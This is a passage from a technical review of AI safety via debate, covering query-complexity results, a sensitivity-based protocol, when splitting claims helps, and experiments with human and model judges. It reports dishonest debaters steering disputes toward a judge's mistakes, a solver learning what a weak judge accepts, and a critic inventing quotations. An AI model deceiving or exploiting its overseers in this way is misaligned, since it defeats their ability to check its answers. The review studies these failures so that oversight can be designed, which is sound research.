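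### Bits of text and human judgments

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debaters' text together, that the judge must inspect to decide correctly. Their main result is that a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is the class PSPACE extended with some fixed advice for each question length.

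The proof uses the same method as doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob gives the address of one gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the address and three more bits, which are Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. By contrast, if the circuit is 1,000 gates deep, following the dispute down from the top could take 1,001 bits.

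For a million-bit question, any protocol needs at least 20 queries if the answer depends on every bit. The paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" for a question of that length, however hard the problem is, but its formula gives about 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates.

Nearly all these bits are parts of an address, which a program can read without error. Only the last step resembles a judgment at a leaf, and in the proof that step is simple logic. It therefore doesn't follow that a person must make 20 hard judgments with 99.75% accuracy each, or that 20 human judgments are enough to settle any large question. The researchers list the number of queries about human values as an open problem, and they assume debaters have unlimited computing power.

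In an earlier line of work, the judge reads only a constant number of bits. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* has the debaters write in a code designed for noisy channels. The code, by Braverman and Rao, lets two parties complete a conversation even if an adversary corrupts nearly an eighth of the bits. Constructions before Drucker's had each debater repeat all previous moves at every turn, which made the debates much longer.

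If a claim is false, the code lets an honest opponent ensure that the written debate differs in a constant fraction of places from every debate that would justify accepting the claim. The other debater then adds a proof that the debate justifies accepting the claim. The judge checks a few randomly chosen bits of the debate and the proof, accepts every true claim, and rejects a false one with at least a constant probability. This doesn't conflict with the log n result, because Drucker doesn't count bits of the question, and the judge picks places at random instead of reading an address.

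The code protects the text of the debate only if the judge follows a procedure that everyone can write out as a circuit. It can't correct a person who misjudges a leaf.

### Choosing subclaims by their importance

Li and colleagues designed a protocol for arguments that are too large to write out, and it doesn't require anyone to know where the flaw is. At each level, Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. Together, her answers must imply the answer she gave for the current claim. Bob then uses her answers, whether or not they are true, to calculate how sensitive the split is, measured by fractional block sensitivity. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for subclaims that matter more to the conclusion. At the leaf, Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

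Suppose the limit on sensitivity is 3, and Alice defends a false claim by saying that six of its nine subclaims are true. At least two of those six must be false, because otherwise at least five of the nine would be true, and so would the claim. Bob picks one of the six at random, so he has at least a one in three chance of picking a false one. If Alice says that only five are true, the sensitivity is 5, which exceeds the limit, and she loses immediately. If she says that all nine are true, at least five must be false, and Bob's chance rises to at least five in nine.

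After d levels, Bob reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^d. At ρ = 3 and depth 4, a dishonest Alice can therefore win up to 80 debates in 81. An honest Alice wins every time if the judge makes no mistakes, so the developers can repeat the debate and reject her answer the first time she loses. They need 242 debates to catch a false answer with 95% probability.

In this protocol, unlike in prover-estimator debate, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. The researchers expect this to make training more stable.

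They also prove that no other method can do much better. The minimum of 922 judgments for 1,024 leaves that must all be true is one case of a general limit. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and Bob and the judge ask for m human judgments, some set of leaves that would reverse the conclusion has a probability of at most m/ρ^d of being checked. To be right at least 95% of the time, Bob and the judge need at least 0.9ρ^d judgments, or 73 in the example.

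The protocol is "instance-optimal" because this limit applies to each individual argument tree, whereas many such results cover only the hardest tree of a given size. The proof assumes that each leaf contains a different question and that the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask a human.

All of this assumes that the judge is never wrong. If the developers reject Alice's answer after one lost debate, an honest Alice needs a correct judgment in every debate, and the δ/m rule applies with m equal to the number of debates. They could instead reject it only if she loses too often. If the judge is wrong at most a fraction e of the time at every leaf, an honest Alice loses at most a fraction e of her debates, and a dishonest one loses at least a fraction (1−e)/ρ^d. With enough debates, the developers can tell the two apart if e is below 1/(ρ^d + 1). This is the same limit as in prover-estimator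 debate when both debaters know the judge's random error rate.

| Rule at each of four splits, nine subclaims | ρ⁴ | Debates to catch a false answer 95% of the time, perfect judge | Highest leaf error if one loss rejects Alice, δ = 5% | Highest leaf error if the developers count losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all nine true | 10.5 | 30 | 0.17% | 8.7% |
| Majority, six of nine true | 81 | 242 | 0.021% | 1.2% |
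| AND, all nine true | 6,561 | 19,654 | 0.00025% | 0.015% |

In the last row, checking all 6,561 leaves once would take less work. Counting losses also takes more debates. In the middle row, with a judge who is wrong up to 0.5% of the time, keeping both kinds of mistake at about 5% would take roughly 1,700 debates.

Bob's probabilities depend only on what Alice has said, so a program could pick the subclaims for him. This would stop a dishonest Bob from steering the debate towards the judge's mistakes. If the judge always misjudges 1% of the leaves in an AND of 1,024, a random choice lands on one of them in only 1% of debates. But it takes about 3,000 debates to catch a lie in that tree, and over that many debates an honest Alice would meet about 30 misjudged leaves. A program also can't use what an honest Bob may know about where the flaw is.

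Wrong verdicts do further damage in training, where debaters learn from thousands of debates. In ordinary online learning, a learner's error rate can approach the rate of wrong feedback, so if 10 of 10,000 labels are wrong, it can eventually approach 0.1%. Lechner and colleagues prove a lower bound on mistakes that grows in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts times the difficulty of the learning problem, and an upper bound of 16 times that product for debaters who cooperate. With 10 wrong verdicts and a problem that leads to 10 mistakes even with perfect feedback, the upper bound is 1,600 mistakes, or 16% of 10,000 debates. The difficulty of the learning problem does not depend on the depth of the argument tree, so the result cannot be used to choose how deep a debate should go.

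### When to split once more

Splitting a claim makes the final judgment easier, but gives errors another level through which to grow. Suppose one more level reduces the leaf error from e to e′. The limit on the error at the root then changes from ρ^d·e to ρ^(d+1)·e′, which is lower only if

e′ < e/ρ.

At ρ = 3, an extra level improves the guarantee for the root only if it reduces a leaf error of 6% to below 2%. Reducing it to 3% halves the judge's error but makes the guarantee 50% worse. For an AND of nine true subclaims, the error must fall below 0.67%. The same rule holds for prover-estimator debate, because the highest leaf error it permits also shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an extra level also multiplies the number of debates by about ρ.

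Splitting claims further usually stops helping at some depth, because people make mistakes even on trivial claims. Suppose ρ is 3, the judge is wrong about the undivided claim 6% of the time, and each split divides the error rate by four until it reaches a minimum of 0.3%.

| Levels of splitting | Leaf error | Highest error at the root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.375% | 3.4% |
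| 3 | 0.3% | 8.1% |

Two levels give the best guarantee here, but the rule compares guarantees for the worst pattern of errors. If errors are independent and the subclaims support each other, splitting the claim can help even when the judge is no more accurate on the subclaims than on the whole claim.

### A clean split and a split that loses context

*VeriTrail* (2025), which describes a system for checking text written by language models, gives an example of a claim that divides well: "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare". The two parts are that the company acquired two startups in 2020 and that these acquisitions were part of its expansion into healthcare. Both must hold, so if they are true, ρ is 2. If a judge is wrong about the full claim 6% of the time, its error rate on each part must be below 3%. The judge might achieve this rate by looking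 up the purchases in the company's accounts and the reason for them in its announcements. The judge must still see the first part while deciding the second, because otherwise "these acquisitions" has no clear meaning.

The claim that two drugs are safe to take together could be split into "drug A is safe" and "drug B is safe". Under the rule, the claim should be split if the judge is wrong about each part only 0.5% of the time. But two safe drugs can be dangerous in combination, so a judge who gets both parts right can still reach the wrong conclusion.

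The rule therefore needs a term for faulty splits. If correct answers to the subclaims give the wrong conclusion with probability f, the error for the claim is at most f + ρe′, and splitting improves the guarantee only if

e′ < (e − f)/ρ.

With e = 6% and ρ = 3, a 3% chance of a faulty split lowers the permitted leaf error from 2% to 1%. If f is 6% or more, no accuracy at the leaves can make up for it. In the drug example, one could add a third subclaim, that A and B don't interact harmfully. If the judge is wrong about that 5% of the time and about each of the others 0.5% of the time, the errors add up to as much as 6%. The split then gains nothing, because the difficult part of the claim is still in one of the leaves.

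The theory usually leaves f out. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check whether the answers to the subclaims settle the claim, and that a debater who offers a bad split loses.

*VetScore* (2026) gives some idea of how often splits go wrong in a system that checks answers to veterinary questions. Of 120 randomly chosen passages that the system had divided into claims, 11 had problems. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a word such as "it" with nothing to refer to, and one produced an uninformative claim. Most of these faults were minor. Correcting the 11 passages changed their scores by 0.07 on average.

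If only the two passages with lost references gave wrong conclusions, f would be 1.7%. With e = 6% and ρ = 2, the judge could then be wrong about each part up to 2.2% of the time. If the five changes of meaning also gave wrong conclusions, f would be 5.8%, and the limit would drop to about 0.1%. Debaters who gain from misleading splits would probably produce more of them than a system with no stake in the result.

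Other work on automatic fact-checking also finds that splitting doesn't always help. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports better results when each subclaim has its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but no benefit, or even harm, when the verdicts are noisy and the evidence is coarse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the benefit varies with input length and verifier strength. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) warns that after a wrong split, even the best possible verdicts on the subclaims can lead to a wrong conclusion. These findings fit the rule but don't test its threshold. Such a test would require measuring ρ, f, and the judge's error on the same claims before and after a split.

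## What measurements of human and model judges show

In the three trees with nine subclaims per split and depth 4, the judge could be wrong on at most 4.8%, 0.62% or 0.0076% of the leaves, depending on how well the subclaims supported each other. Nobody seems to have measured a judge's error rate at the leaves of such a tree. Researchers have measured how often judges are right about a whole question after a short debate, and in most of these experiments judges are wrong far more than 4.8% of the time. (Calculations without a named source again come from none.)

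### Early experiments, with the evidence hidden

In the 2018 digit experiment, the judge was more accurate with pixels chosen in a debate than with random pixels. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Irving and colleagues did not test having one program choose all the pixels, so the experiment doesn't show that the judge needs a second debater.

Later experiments used questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Michael and colleagues found that people judged 84% of questions correctly after a debate between two other people, and 74% after hearing a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where the debaters were language models, human judges were correct 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and model judges 76%, compared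 with 48%.

A judge who can't see the story learns something from every quotation, whoever supplies it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has a smaller advantage over a single adviser when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the earlier gain came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. In most of the newer experiments, judges either see everything relevant to the question or already have an opinion about it.

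### People who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half the judges had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. In 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In another 448 sessions, a single copy defended a side chosen at random. A session took about 11 minutes.

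Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with the single adviser it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of this difference came from judges with mainstream views, who ended at 71.1% after debates and about 56% after hearing one adviser. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The single adviser did the most harm to people who had started out right. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer and nobody argued back, these judges kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. When a judge had started out wrong, a truthful adviser succeeded 74.7% of the time, so the truth was easier to argue for than a falsehood.

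Calibration was also better after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after hearing one adviser (lower is better). Always saying 50% would score 0.25. A judge who was right 70.1% of the time and always said 70% would score 0.21, so these judges' stated confidence was less useful than a constant 70%. They were overconfident in both conditions, most of all when they stated confidence above 80%.

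*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a similar experiment with 507 people, divided among five conditions. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each made three statements of at most 100 words.

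Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but stayed roughly the same with a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate percentages imply 92 judges, which gives the 57.6% a margin of error of about ten points either way. The rise is statistically significant, but these judges started below 50%, so a debate that only made them doubt a false belief would also have raised their accuracy. The result is therefore good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that people judge better than chance after a debate.

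These people began 22 points lower than the judges in the COVID-19 study, could not question the debaters and read much shorter arguments. Their lower final accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they were worse judges.

More confident verdicts were more often right here too, up to a point. When the researchers pooled these judges with those who later deliberated in groups, 61.3% of the verdicts after a debate were right. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 left 27.6% of the verdicts, of which 75.0% were right, so a designer who used that threshold would still find a quarter of the verdicts accepted to be wrong. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so 85 isn't exactly a stated probability of 85%.

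Combining several people's verdicts also helped. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Model judges

Models did at least as well as people on the COVID-19 claims. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, 70.7%. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their human judges, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew these details. Every type of model judge did better with a debate than with one adviser.

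The models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave mixed results. The table shows some of these results for judges given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
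| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Debate did not correct Claude Sonnet 4 judges that were instructed to hold a false belief. Their accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, although the instructions also asked them to change their view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

Rahman and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser, while the table compares a model's answer before and after the debate. Their debaters could also cite sources the judge did not have. The models in the table probably knew the relevant facts from training, so they had little to learn from the debate and could still be misled by it. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

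Panels of seven model judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion led the minority to join the majority, and members with the right answer gave it up more often than members with the wrong answer switched to it. But discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven, which used several models with different personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

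### Whether the judge checks the criticism

A judge at a leaf has to check a small claim. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues come closer to this task, because the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out the rule behind example grids. A critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct.

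The table shows how much the judge's score changed compared with when the judge heard only the solver defend the answer. The score is averaged over correct and incorrect answers and runs from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking, based on a review of transcripts.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked, solver alone | Judge checked, debate |
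|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points but hardly changed the share of right answers they rejected.

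*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives two examples. In one, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s. The program rejected s only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. On its own, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the minimum and gave a failing case, n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum can't be less than 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

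In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, cited a special case in the n = 0 row that did not exist in the code, and confidently dismissed the objection. The disputed claim was about as small as a leaf can be, and the judge could have settled it by reading a few lines, so making a claim small doesn't guarantee that the judge will check it.

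A better judge does not always improve debate results either. For the Qwen pair with the larger judge, replacing that judge with a model as strong as the debaters raised the score without a critic from 69 to 81, but the score with a debate stayed at about 83 or 84. In all three pairs where debate helped, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own. The judge had already gained what it could from the critic, so further improvement required a critic that found more of the flaws.

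These gains also depend on the prompt. The original instructions told the Qwen judge to be sceptical of the solver. With simpler instructions, the judge's performance without a critic improved, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. For the two pairs that showed no benefit, the experiment rules out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points, but not smaller ones.

### More rounds

Letting the debaters reply to each other made no measurable difference in these experiments. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

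Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies training with debate, found that extra rounds can matter when the solver is trying to please the judge. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. They worked out which solution would win if each side could pick the best of several samples, which imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model. The judges were weaker open models that gave a probability without reasoning first.

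On the programming questions, choosing the judge's preferred solution raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further. A reply also helped on grid puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs in Lean. For programming and grids, the gains were larger than when the solver was given the same amount of extra text to think in. Choosing the best criticism instead of a typical one made no clear difference. The main results cover only 28 questions, so small effects would be hard to detect.

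Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, and adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer. They measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if a judge's verdicts always match the truth, 0 if they are unrelated to it and −1 if they are always wrong. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers.

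They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This judge stayed most accurate when given both a criticism and a reply, less accurate with a criticism alone, and least accurate with no critic. With a reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with a criticism alone. A reply had not helped the normal judge. With the weakened judge, however, the critic often invented quotations, and the solver answered in capitals and bold type.

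Replies may help mainly when the judge can't do the checking itself, which would explain why the findings about them differ. The judges tested by Elasky and colleagues and the normal judge of Kenton and colleagues could reason before deciding, and a reply added nothing for them. The weakened judge and the judges used by Arcadia Alignment had little or no room to reason, and a reply usually helped. The comparison between the normal and the weakened judge supports this explanation, because both faced a solver trained to win. But that comparison covers only mathematics problems, and the explanation doesn't account for why replies did harm on the Lean proofs.

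### Debaters who both expect to win

Some forms of debate also need calibrated debaters, such as prover-estimator debate, where the estimator has to give a probability for every subclaim. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested how well models judge their own chances of winning. Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy motions, with three speeches per side. After each speech, the debaters privately stated their probability of winning.

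Since one side wins and the other loses, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should average 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end, after each side had read the other's objections. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more.

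Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves to test whether models were highly confident of winning because they believed their opponents were weaker. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%.

This experiment measures confidence in winning rather than confidence that a claim is true, and policy motions have no known right answer. The models also received no reward for accurate probabilities, which training with a proper scoring rule would provide. Still, the experiment shows that reading an opponent's case doesn't automatically make a model less sure of its own. A designer who uses untrained debaters' stated confidence to guide the debate should expect both debaters to overstate it.

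### Short exchanges and deep trees

In all the recent experiments described here, the judge decides the original question, so the argument tree has depth zero. The debaters may concentrate on one detail, but the rules never have the judge settle the debate by ruling on a subclaim instead.

| Study | Judges and debates | Result | Longest exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, 448 debates | 70.1% right, Brier score 0.231 | Three rounds on one claim |
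| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | About 92 people, one debate each | 57.6% right | Three statements per side |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five model judges, 976 code or 120 grid problems each | Three judges improved by 14 to 16 points | Answer and two rounds of speeches |
| Arcadia Alignment | Several model judges, 28 questions | Critic prevented a loss of solver accuracy on code | Solution, criticism, reply |
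| Kenton and colleagues | One fixed model judge during training | Verdicts tracked the truth for longer with a critic | Solution, criticism, reply |
| Prasad and Nguyen | 60 debates, debaters' own forecasts | 83.3% average confidence of winning | Three speeches per side |

Arcadia Alignment calls debates with more rounds "deeper", but every round is about the same solution. Next, the researchers hope to study rules that split a problem into simpler subclaims. The number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so their method quickly gets expensive. With one criticism and one reply, it already took about 52,500 calls and $500 per question.

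Experiments at depth zero can show whether an opponent helps, which tricks fool a judge and how far to trust stated confidence. They can't show how errors grow from one level to the next, or how much more accurate a judge is on smaller claims. In OpenAI's trials, human debaters narrowed the dispute round by round, and Guan and Hou trained models to split claims, but neither group reported how often the judge was wrong at the leaves.

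Accuracy on whole questions is not a direct measure of accuracy at a leaf, because leaves should be easier. If they were no easier, debate would fail almost at once. With nine true subclaims pooled by majority, even a single split requires a leaf error below 28% in the worst case, and the judges of the COVID-19 claims were wrong 29.9% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an error rate of 4.0% after debates. That looks low enough for the most stable of the three trees, but the sample is too small to be sure. The judge made about 8 mistakes in 198 verdicts, so the true error rate could be about 7% even if the verdicts were independent. They were not, because the researchers showed the judge each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped, which makes the estimate less certain.

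### The cost of verifying a judge

To show that a judge is accurate enough, someone has to check its verdicts on leaves with known answers. If the judge makes no mistakes on about 3/e random leaves, its error rate is below e with 95% confidence. (The exact condition for n leaves is (1−e)^n ≤ 0.05.)

The table applies this to the three trees. It also gives the number of leaves needed if the judge makes one mistake, and the time a test with no mistakes would take at 11 minutes per leaf, the average session length in the COVID-19 experiment.

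| Leaf error must be below | Leaves to check, no mistakes | Leaves to check, one mistake | Judging time, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 62 | 98 | 11 hours |
| 0.62% | 480 | 770 | 90 hours |
| 0.0076% | 39,000 | 62,000 | 7,200 hours |

The first test is easy, and the second is about the size of the largest human experiment in this section. The third would take one person more than three years of full-time work, for a tree with only 6,561 leaves. Keeping the root error to 5%, rather than just below one half, would make each test ten times longer.

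A good judge can also fail such a test. If its true error rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of making no mistakes. To pass 74% of the time, its error rate must be a tenth of the limit. A developer who expects a few mistakes should therefore plan for a larger sample from the start.

The answer key has to be more accurate than the judge. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect judge will appear to be wrong 1% of the time, and no sample will be large enough to show an error rate below 0.62%. The statements about scientific developments could contain such errors, because the researchers wrote them and no experts in those fields checked them.

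A judge's accuracy on a random sample of leaves is also weak evidence of its accuracy on the leaves that debaters choose. A judge that is wrong about one leaf in a thousand has a 62% chance of passing the test with 480 leaves. But if a trained liar can steer every debate to one of the misjudged leaves, the same judge will be wrong in every debate. Kenton and colleagues observed a milder version of this, in which an unchanged judge became less accurate as the solver learned what the judge would accept.

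The test leaves should therefore come from debates between trained debaters, including some in which the dishonest side has practised against this judge. Since debaters keep learning, a result from early in training may not hold later, and each new test needs fresh leaves. Someone must also know the right answers to those leaves, which is possible for code and mathematics but much harder for questions people can't answer themselves.
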